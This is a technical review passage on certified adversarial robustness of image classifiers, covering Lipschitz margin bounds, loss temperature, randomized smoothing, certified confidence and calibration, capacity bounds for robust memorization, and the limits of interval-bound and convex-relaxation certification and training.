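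A cruder bound comes from the slope of the sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−m)) that turns a two-class score into a probability. Luo and colleagues show that its exact Lipschitz constant is 1/4, where some earlier papers had listed 1. The probability therefore changes by at most L/4 per unit of distance, which gives 2q − 1 ≤ (L/4)(D − 2r). For L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, this again caps q at 0.525, whereas a constant of 1 would have given 0.6. For L = 50, the bound exceeds 1 and does not restrict q, because it treats the sigmoid as equally steep everywhere, although the sigmoid flattens as the probability nears 0 or 1.

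### Multiplying the scores by a constant

Raising L raises the cap on confidence without changing the cap on the radii. For example, multiplying every score by 50 multiplies both the margin and L by 50, so confidence goes up while the decision boundary and every certified radius stay the same. Béthune and colleagues use the same argument in reverse, dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant to get a network with L = 1 that makes the same decisions and so has the same accuracy and robustness.

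A model with the score W·x and two training points on a line, at −1 and 1, can become more confident at both points while their robustness radii stay the same. For every positive W, the boundary is at 0 and both points have a radius of 1. The confidence at each point is 0.731 for W = 1 and 0.993 for W = 5. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as W grows, so no value of W minimises it.

The same thing happens in unconstrained networks. Béthune and colleagues proved that if training drives the cross-entropy loss towards zero on a set with at least two labels, L grows without limit and every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. When they trained an ordinary network on MNIST, the largest weight-matrix norm grew about fivefold in 25 epochs (passes through the training set), while validation accuracy stayed around 99%.

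A two-class confidence of 0.993, which is equivalent to a margin of 5, therefore certifies a radius of 5 if L is 1 but only 0.1 if L is 50. L depends on the units of the input. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies D by 255 and divides L by 255, so only the product L·D is comparable between systems.

### Temperature and offsets in training

Rescaling a trained network's scores does not change its radii, but rescaling them inside the training loss changes which network training produces. A network with L fixed at 1 cannot reduce its loss to zero by scaling up its scores. For two points from different classes at distance 1, the margins add up to at most 1, so the average cross-entropy loss cannot fall below 0.474 even when both points are classified correctly. Because the total margin is limited, the scale of the scores in the loss determines how training distributes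 it among the points.

Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor τ before computing the loss. They call τ the temperature, but most papers divide the scores by the temperature, so a high τ here corresponds to a low temperature elsewhere. At a point with margin m, the pull towards a larger margin is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(τm)). For τ = 1, this expression is 0.475 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.378 at a margin of 0.5, so training keeps widening margins that are already large. For τ = 20, the two values are 0.119 and 0.00005, so training concentrates on points that are misclassified or close to the boundary. A small τ therefore favours a large average margin, even if some points are misclassified, while a large τ favours accuracy.

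The effect appears in small 1-Lipschitz networks that Béthune and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, changing only τ between networks. The table shows the networks' accuracy on held-out images and their certified accuracy on the same images at three ℓ2 radii.

| τ | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
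| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best τ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the radius grows, so a developer has to choose the radius before tuning the loss. A smaller τ also made the certificates tighter. At radius 0.14 and τ = 8, the network withstood a standard attack on 52.5% of images but had certificates for only 30.8%. At τ = 0.25, the figures were 39.5% and 37.0%. Béthune and colleagues argue that the usual default of τ = 1 partly explains the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks as inaccurate. With better-tuned losses, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

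The final τ seems to matter more than the values used earlier in training. On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers started one network at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, then changed both to τ = 2 during training. The two networks ended with validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and agreed on 93.5% of the validation images.

An offset is a number subtracted from the true class's score inside the loss, so the true class must lead by more than the offset before the loss assigns it a high probability. Brau and colleagues give √2·L·r as a typical value, with L here measured on the whole vector of scores. Moving the input a distance r can reduce the true class's lead over any other class by at most this amount. The probability computed with the offset is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case confidence in the safe region, and minimising the loss raises that bound. If the temperature is also very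 low, the loss is close to zero wherever the margin exceeds the offset, so training stops increasing the margin at points that already have the required radius.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, normally set the offset to 1/4, which corresponds to a radius of 0.18. They raised it to √2, a radius of 1, to fit the CIFAR-10 training images as robustly as possible. Brau and colleagues describe two later refinements, one that sets the offset at each point according to the runner-up class and one that reduces the pull on points whose margin comfortably exceeds the target.

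Two networks can fit the same training points almost perfectly and have very different robustness radii. Béthune and colleagues trained two networks with L = 1 and the same simple architecture on the CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, using a different loss for each. With cross-entropy and τ = 256, the network fitted 99.9% of the labels, but only 38.2% held at radius 0.14. With a loss that heavily penalised margins below 0.14, the network fitted 99.8%, and 91% held at that radius.

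Prach and Lampert isolated the role of scale differently, using a loss that divides each image's scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t, then applies an offset of 1. With t = 0, the division cancels any overall scale, so making the scores larger relative to the network's Lipschitz constant does not lower the loss. The network trained this way reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. With t = 0.1, small scores stay small after the division, and the same architecture reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

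### Vote shares under randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has its own version of the margin limit, with the noise level σ in the place of 1/L. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to class A. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier is. With two classes, let p_u be the vote share for the true label at u, and p_v the share for the true label at v. Class A's share at v is then 1 − p_v, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_v) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_v). Comparing u and v gives

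Φ⁻¹(p_u) + Φ⁻¹(p_v) ≤ D/σ.

If D is 1 and the two shares are equal, each can be at most 0.841 when σ = 0.5 and at most 0.977 when σ = 0.25. The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so both limits correspond to a radius of 0.5, half of D. A vote share, like a softmax confidence, is a poor measure of robustness unless its scale is known.

The result also holds if the smoothed classifier averages softmax probabilities instead of counting votes. Multiplying the base network's scores by a constant can make its individual predictions more confident but cannot raise the average above these caps.

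At the edges of the safe regions, the worst-case vote share is at most Φ((D − 2r)/(2σ)). For D = 1 and r = 0.4, this cap is 0.579 at σ = 0.5 and 0.655 at σ = 0.25, and a worst-case share of 0.99 requires σ to be 0.043 or less. But less noise makes a given radius harder to certify from samples. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, so certifying a radius of 0.4 requires σ to be at least 0.105, which caps the worst-case vote share at about 0.83. Certifying that radius at σ = 0.043 would take about 10²¹ copies, by the formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

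### Certifying the confidence value

Randomized smoothing counts each prediction as one vote, regardless of the base network's confidence, so a certified radius for the label gives no useful lower bound on that confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared the two quantities on smoothed networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low confidence and large radii.

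Kumar and colleagues certify the confidence itself. Their smoothed classifier averages the softmax probabilities over noisy copies of the input, and the certificate gives a radius within which the predicted class's average stays above a chosen threshold. The simpler of their two bounds uses only this average. If the average is p at the original input, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) anywhere within distance R, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The worst case is a base network whose output jumps from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary, as it is when the smoothed classifier counts votes instead of averaging probabilities.

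The second, refined bound uses the whole distribution of probabilities over the noisy copies. Suppose that 80% of the copies give the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the other 20% give it 0.6, for an average of 0.84. At a distance of σ/2, the simple bound guarantees an average of only 0.69. Because every copy scored at least 0.6, the refined bound reduces only the contribution from the extra 0.3 on 80% of the copies. It guarantees 0.6 + 0.3·Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − 0.5) = 0.79, ignoring sampling error. In the experiments, which used 100,000 copies per image, the refined bound certified clearly more images than the simple one at a given threshold and radius.

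The method certifies that a network's confidence will not fall below a threshold, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it does not certify that the confidence is accurate. For example, a network that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time can have a valid certificate.

### Certifying calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. The expected calibration error estimates the mismatch by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. If a model labels every training point correctly, its accuracy is 1 in every bin, and its expected calibration error on those points is 1 minus its average confidence. The model is then calibrated on the training set only if it gives every point full confidence,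 which will usually be too high on new data, where it makes mistakes.

An attacker can make a model's confidence badly calibrated without changing its predicted labels. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) searched for perturbations that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, perturbations of size 2/255 raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% with accuracy unchanged. A lender that sets interest rates by a model's confidence would misprice its loans under such an attack, even though the model's default predictions stayed the same.

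Adversarial training reduced the damage from attacks, but the model was less well calibrated to begin with. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 9.0% before any attack and 13.5% after the most harmful attack of that size. An attack that raised its confidence in its own predictions cut the error to 0.9%, which suggests that the model had been underconfident.

Emde and colleagues start from predictions with two certificates at radius R. One fixes the label, and the other keeps the confidence between a lower and an upper bound, as Kumar and colleagues' method does. They first bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the worst case, the confidence of every correct prediction falls to its lower bound and that of every wrong prediction rises to its upper bound.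 Suppose a correct prediction's confidence of 0.9 could fall to 0.7, and a wrong prediction's confidence of 0.6 could rise to 0.8. The Brier score for the two is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.365 with one, and this limit is exact given the confidence bounds.

The calibration error is harder to bound because changing a confidence can move a prediction into another bin, and because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. For example, one correct and one wrong prediction, both with confidence 0.5, give a calibration error of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. Emde and colleagues therefore search over bin assignments and confidences together, using a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous ones. Their solver only approximates the maximum and can understate the worst case, so the result is an estimate, not a proven bound. They also report that training on perturbations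 chosen to damage calibration can improve the certified figures.

*CalCErt* (2026), a method for medical image classifiers, bounds the error one bin at a time. It keeps only predictions far enough from the edges of their bin that a perturbation of size R should not move them out. The bound is the sum of the calibration error measured on the sample, an allowance for sampling error, and an allowance for how far a perturbation can shift confidence. The last allowance uses a first-order approximation, which treats confidence as changing at a constant rate around each input. If that rate changes sharply within distance R, confidence could shift by more than the allowance, so this guarantee is weaker than a certificate based on a proven Lipschitz constant.

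Controlling sampling error alone can require a very large sample. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives guaranteed upper bounds on calibration error from a finite sample, with no attacker choosing the inputs. In one of its settings, bounding the error to within about 0.02 took about ten million samples, 200 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

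## Which networks can fit the data with a fixed radius, and which can be proved to

If the separation D exceeds 2r, some function gives the right label throughout every safe region, with confidence as high as desired. A developer also needs a neural network of practical size that computes such a function and a method that can prove the radius at every training point.

### How many parameters a robust fit needs

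A network robustly memorizes N training points if it gives the correct label throughout every safe region. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how many parameters (weights and biases) a ReLU network needs to do this when inputs have d coordinates. They express the difficulty as the robustness ratio

ρ = r/(D/2),

which runs from 0, where the network only has to fit the points themselves, to 1, where safe regions touch. Only the ratio matters. Multiplying every input by a constant multiplies r and D by the same constant, and the network can adapt by rescaling its first-layer weights.

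At ρ = 0, about √N parameters are enough for any dataset and necessary for some, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number can be smaller than N because one high-precision weight can encode the labels of many points. For larger ρ, Kim and colleagues proved that the numbers in the table are enough. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the d extra parameters needed to read the input. The last column gives the range of ρ for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the values for the CIFAR-10 training set.

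| Robustness ratio | Sufficient parameters | Range for CIFAR-10's size |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | up to 0.00000007 |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with a small error | up to 0.0036 |
| above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ | above 0.0036 |

Robustness therefore requires extra parameters except at radii far too small to be useful. The cats and horses in CIFAR-10 allow an ℓ2 radius of about 4, so even a modest radius of 0.14 gives a ratio of 0.035, which is in the last row.

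In the middle row, the network may mislabel a small share of each safe region's volume. That share can be as small as desired, but an attacker could search for the mislabeled points, so this result does not provide a certified radius. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier construction by Egosi and colleagues avoids these errors with about N parameters.

For the hardest datasets, the number of parameters must be at least of the order of

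(ρ²·min(N, d) + 1)·d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)·√N.

The first term comes from the width (number of units) of the first layer. Suppose there are d + 1 training points, where one is the origin and each of the others has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The origin has one label and the other points share another, so D = 1 and r = ρ/2.

Let the first layer have m units and weight matrix W. If W maps two inputs to the same values, the network gives both the same label. But it must give different labels to any input x within r of a coordinate point and any input x′ within r of the origin. The differences x − x′ fill a ball of radius 2r = ρ around the coordinate point, so W must not map anything in that ball to zero.

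The vectors that W maps to zero form a subspace with at least d − m dimensions. The squared distances from the d coordinate points to this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one of them is m/d or less. That point's ball avoids the subspace only if ρ² ≤ m/d, so m must be at least ρ²d. For general N, Kim and colleagues proved that some dataset requires a width of at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d). For 50,000 images of 3,072 coordinates, this bound is 31 at ρ = 0.1, 768 at ρ = 0.5 and 2,489 at ρ = 0.9.

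For ℓ∞ distances, some dataset requires a width of min(N − 1, d) whenever ρ exceeds 1/2. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, ρ is 0.66 for SVHN, so the worst-case width is 3,072. For CIFAR-10, ρ is 0.29 and the bound is 263.

Convolutional networks easily meet these width requirements. A layer with 64 small filters produces 65,536 outputs from a 32 × 32 image with fewer than 2,000 parameters, because it applies the same weights at every position. The parameter counts above assume fully connected layers, and the lower bounds describe the worst possible dataset, so real images may need much smaller networks. The bounds also leave a wide gap at ρ = 0.5, where the formulas give about 2.4 million necessary parameters and 29 billion sufficient ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

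High confidence requires almost no extra parameters. If a network outputs exactly 1 throughout one class's safe regions and exactly 2 throughout the other's, one more weight and bias can turn these outputs into scores of −5 and 5. The worst-case confidence is then 0.993 at every training point.

### The law of robustness

A network that robustly memorizes its training points may still change very steeply between safe regions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

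(ε/σ)·√(Nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the model's output varies smoothly with them. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere have this property when scaled so that a typical input has length about 1.

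The proof starts with one fixed function and labels chosen by coin flips. The function is nearly constant, so for at least one of the two labels, it comes close to that label only on a rare set of inputs, with probability about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all N points is therefore about e^(−Nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so it is likely to include one that fits only if p is at least about Nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(Nd/p).

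For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million. A smooth fit to noisy labels would need about that many parameters, and a model with 1.5 million would need a Lipschitz constant about ten times as large. Bubeck and Sellke show that N(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit when the points are well separated, by placing one smooth bump around each training point.

The law assumes noisy labels, so it does not prove that a small network cannot fit well-separated, correctly labeled images smoothly. Without noise, even a family of small networks might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a real task as noise, but they call their comparison with real data highly speculative.

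In that comparison, they replace the number of pixels with an estimate of how many dimensions the images really vary in. For MNIST, this gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues, networks began to reach good robust accuracy at somewhere between 0.2 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the estimated requirement is 10 to 100 billion parameters, about 100 times the size of the networks researchers were training robustly in 2021.

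In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove a weaker bound, of order √(N/p), for any distribution on a bounded region. They also prove a bound of order N^(1/d) for models of any size. With 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, N^(1/d) is 1.004, so that bound matters in practice only when the number of points is exponential in the dimension. The original law used squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension by Das and colleagues to a broad family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

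### A robust network that interval bounds cannot certify

Even when a network has the required radius at every training point, a proof method may fail to show it. Suppose three training points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, and the middle one has a positive label while the other two have negative labels. The separation is 2, so any radius below 1 is possible. The network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

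computes 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. All three points therefore have a true radius of 1.

Interval bound propagation cannot prove a radius of 0.8 at the middle point. The input lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.8. Subtracting both from 1 gives an output between −0.6 and 1. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative, although the true minimum is 0.2. The two ReLUs cannot both reach 0.8 at the same input, but the method bounds each one separately. For this network, it can prove only radii below 0.5 at the middle point.

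A different network avoids the problem:

h(x) = 2·ReLU(1 − 2.5·[ReLU(x − 0.8) + ReLU(−x − 0.8)]) − 1.

When x is between −0.8 and 0.8, both inner ReLUs are 0 and interval bounds give an output of exactly 1. When x is between 1.2 and 2.8, the first inner ReLU is at least 0.4, which makes the outer ReLU 0 and the output exactly −1. The same happens on the other side. Interval bounds now prove a radius of 0.8 at all three points. At the middle point they can prove radii up to 0.9, but they fail between 0.9 and 1, even though h is still robust there.

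This remaining failure is unavoidable. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no ReLU network lets interval bounds certify these three points at every radius below 1. If a network is robust at all those radii, its output must be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both. The paper proves that whenever a network gives the same output at two such inputs, interval bounds on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. A radius slightly below 1 covers that smaller interval, so the bounds at that radius include 0 and certification fails.

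By the theorem, no single network can be certified by interval bounds at every radius up to the point where the regions touch. The theorem still allows a certified fit at one fixed radius, such as the one h provides at 0.8.

### Why a fixed radius escapes the impossibility

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this one. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a wider class of activation functions.

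The two theorems are compatible because the tolerance δ can depend on the radius. At a fixed radius r with D > 2r, a continuous score can have a margin of at least some m > 0 throughout every safe region. Choosing δ smaller than m gives a network that interval bounds can certify at every training point. As r approaches D/2, the worst-case margin of any continuous score shrinks to zero, so no single positive δ is small enough for all radii.

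The network h also generalizes directly to any finite dataset with two classes, A and B, and an ℓ∞ separation above 2r. For each A point u, add up how far the input x lies outside u's safe region in each coordinate k:

e_u(x) = Σ_k [ReLU(x_k − u_k − r) + ReLU(u_k − r − x_k)].

Then define a bump b_u(x) = ReLU(1 − e_u(x)/(D − 2r)), and let the score be 10·(Σ_u b_u(x) − 1/2), where the sum runs over all A points.

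In u's safe region, every term of e_u is 0, so interval bounds show that b_u is exactly 1 and the score is at least 5. In the safe region of a B point, at least one coordinate differs from u's by D − r or more, so e_u is at least D − 2r and b_u is exactly 0. Because b_u is 0 there for every A point u, the score is −5. Interval bounds therefore prove the correct label throughout every safe region, with confidence of at least 0.993.

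For two classes of 25,000 images each, with 3,072 coordinates per image, the first layer of this network has about 154 million units. The general construction of the 2019 theorem instead places bumps on a grid, which has about 10^925 points even with only two values per coordinate. The smaller network is a poor classifier, because it memorizes the A images and outputs B everywhere else. But it shows that interval bounds do not limit how well some network can fit the training points at a fixed ℓ∞ radius below D/2.

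Depth matters, however, because this network has two hidden layers. Mirman and colleagues considered points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. Half the separation is 1, so a radius α is also the robustness ratio. They proved that for any α up to 1 and any set of at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 such points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, a network with one hidden layer cannot both output the exact label at every point and have interval bounds that certify radius α at every point. This minimum is 8 points for α = 0.8 and 25 points for α = 0.1, however wide the layer is.

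The output of a network with one hidden layer can alternate only if units with upward slopes and units with downward slopes repeatedly cancel each other. Interval bounds add the sizes of these slopes without cancelling them, so the bounds widen as the alternations increase. Even so, for any finite set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues give a formula for a network with one hidden layer that is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between points.

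### Local and global Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz certificate can prove a radius of 1 at all three points, which interval bounds cannot do with any ReLU network. The function 1 − |x| never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. Its margin is also 1 at each point, and dividing the margin by L gives the certified radius of 1.

But a program has to find an upper bound on L first. The two layers of f each have norm √2, so the usual product bound is 2 and the certified radius is only 0.5. The proof then fails, as it does with interval bounds, because it does not use the fact that the two ReLUs are never active together.

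Replacing the global constant with a local one, which bounds the rate of change only within the safe region of the point being certified, can give tighter certificates. For a given network, the local constant is never larger than the global one, so it certifies at least as many points. Leino and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if one can choose a different function. If a classifier's local constants certify radius r at every point of a finite set, some function gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with one global constant.

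Certified points with different labels must be more than 2r apart. The score (L/2)(d_B − d_A), which reaches the cap on confidence, is therefore above L·r at every A point and below −L·r at every B point, as the certificates require. Leino and colleagues use a similar score that grows with the distance to the nearest-neighbour boundary between the classes, and extend the result to more than two classes.

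They caution that training may not find such a function, and that the computed bound on L may be too loose to certify it. Both problems concern finding a suitable network. According to Baader, Mirman and Vechev, Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant if they use GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values. When D exceeds 2r, the required score has some slack, so a close enough approximation also certifies every training point.

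Brau and colleagues describe an even more demanding design, the signed distance classifier. The size of its score equals the input's distance to the decision boundary and its sign gives the class, so the certified radius is exact.

Architecture seems to matter in practice. Tobler and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network for global robustness on CIFAR-10 and reached 57.7% accuracy, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced globally robust models. They suggest such networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and globally robust on this data. Loose layer-by-layer bounds on the Lipschitz constant could also explain the result, since they force training to shrink weights more than the true constant requires.

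### Tighter relaxations

Splitting the safe region into pieces can make a failed interval proof succeed. In the example with f, we can split the interval from −0.8 to 0.8 at 0. On the right half, ReLU(−x) is always 0, so the output lies between 0.2 and 1, and the left half gives the same bounds. Branch and bound keeps splitting until it proves robustness or finds a counterexample. But the number of cases can double with each ReLU that is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, and the general problem is NP-complete.

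Another approach keeps more information about how values depend on each other. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 as y + ReLU(x − y). The largest possible output is 1, but interval bounds give an upper limit of 2. The triangle relaxation, the tightest convex description of a single ReLU, bounds ReLU(a) above by (a + 1)/2 when a lies between −1 and 1. The output is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which gives an upper limit of 1.5.

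*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that rewriting the network cannot close this gap completely. A relaxation that handles one ReLU at a time cannot give exact bounds on every box for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. Tighter relaxations do help with functions of a single input. For every convex piecewise linear function of this kind, some network has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, which is not true under interval bounds.

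Multi-neuron relaxations describe several values jointly. In the example, they can include the constraint that ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, which gives the exact limit of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that, for every continuous piecewise linear function and any convex input region with flat sides, such a relaxation gives exact bounds for some network that computes the function. They also proved that the relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large on other networks, no matter how many ReLUs in a layer it treats jointly. Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness unless they cover the whole network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev formalized all the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

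These results concern exact bounds, but certifying a label only requires a positive lower bound on the margin. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius below D/2, some network achieves this with plain interval bounds. Tighter relaxations may still allow a smaller network or certify one that has already been trained. The network in the exactness proof is impractical because constructing it requires the bounds that the relaxation is supposed to find. For branch and bound, Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-ReLU relaxation in the worst case, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

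### Training on the bounds

Networks that resist attacks can be very hard to certify if they were trained without regard to the proof method. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) adversarially trained a network on MNIST for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. It withstood a strong attack on 98.97% of test images, but a leading branch-and-bound verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design trained with interval bounds withstood attacks on 98.27% of images, and the verifier certified it on 98.26%.

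Certified training minimizes a loss based on proven bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines the certified loss as the cross-entropy loss with each margin replaced by its proven lower bound in the safe region. With two classes and a lower bound of 2, the certified loss is 0.127. The true worst-case loss, −ln q, is no larger than this, so the worst-case confidence q is at least e^(−0.127), or 0.88. A certified loss near zero at every training point would therefore prove that the network predicts the correct label with high confidence throughout every safe region.

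The certified loss penalizes loose bounds as well as real weaknesses. Training can reduce this loss by tightening the bounds, which restricts the weights, or by switching units off so they add no uncertainty. Either change can make the data harder to fit. *CTBENCH* measures tightness as the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds, estimated on a locally linear version of the network. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to zero, so their interval bounds were loose and they relied on a stronger verifier after training. Networks trained for larger radii had much higher ratios. On CIFAR-10, certified training also failed to keep more units active at the larger radius, even with the newest methods.

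Several newer losses therefore relax the requirement. SABR searches for a damaging input within the safe region, then propagates interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss at an input found by an attack. These losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't certify anything, and the developer has to run a verifier afterwards.

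In the *CTBENCH* experiments on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP improved on plain interval training much more at the smaller radius. At 2/255, it raised test accuracy from 67.5% to 78.8% and certified accuracy from 56.0% to 64.4%. At the usual radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), it raised test accuracy from 48.5% to 54.3% but certified accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.4%.

The training images allow a perfect fit at 8/255, since D/2 is larger, at 0.106. The researchers increased the regularization (a penalty on large weights) until training and validation performance roughly matched, so with such low figures the networks must have been far from fitting their training images too. Weaker regularization would probably have fitted those images better, since training settings from earlier papers often led to strong overfitting.

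Training with tighter relaxations has usually produced worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though tighter relaxations seem like an obvious way to reduce the damage. Baader, Müller and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations give losses that are discontinuous or overly sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes them hard to minimize. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might work better, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

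Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to tune each method for both ordinary and certified accuracy, then compared the best trade-offs each could reach. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned. Their tuning improved on earlier results, but they also found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger radii. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did better when ordinary accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

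*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than networks trained only to resist attacks. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that, for ℓ∞ distances, any network has a counterpart that is about as accurate and that interval bounds can certify about as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. Their theorem implies that the gap is not inherent in interval bounds. They conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimizer was unsuccessful.

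## What trained networks achieve on training points and on new data

Trained networks can come close to a perfect certified fit on real training images, although the networks in the *CTBENCH* experiments stayed far from one. Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, one convolutional and the other an eight-layer fully connected network (MLP). They trained the networks for 3,000 epochs without the usual augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and masks images so that a network rarely sees the same input twice.

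Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The MLP reached almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the radius of 0.14 (36/255) that researchers usually report for such networks. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. The robust fit to the training images seems to need very long training, so a network trained for less time can look incapable of it.

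The MLP's fit was also confident. With L = 1, a certified radius of 1 requires the true class to lead every other class by at least √2. The loss divides the scores by a temperature of 1/4, which raises this minimum lead to about 5.7. With ten classes, the probability of the true label is then at least 0.97 at the training point. Within a distance of 0.5 from that point, at least half of this minimum lead remains, so the probability is at least 0.65. At the edge of the safe region, the certificate guarantees only that the true label stays ahead.

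These results show that the networks had enough capacity for 50,000 images. Prach and Lampert caution that a robust fit to the whole distribution of such images may need more capacity.

The 1-Lipschitz layers don't explain the poor test results either. One architecture built from them reached either 93.2% accuracy with no certified images or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on a constant in the loss. To make this possible, Prach and Lampert replaced the usual near-identity starting weights with random orthogonal ones and moved all normalization into the loss. No value of the constant gave good results on both measures.

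### How certified accuracy grows with the amount of data

Prach and Lampert also trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy at radius 0.14 by about 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the curve of accuracy against data size started almost flat, and on MNIST it levelled off near the top. The three data sets together suggest an S-shaped curve. More computation on the same data helped much less. With long enough training, the MLP did about as well as the convolutional network, whose built-in assumptions about images normally give it a large advantage.

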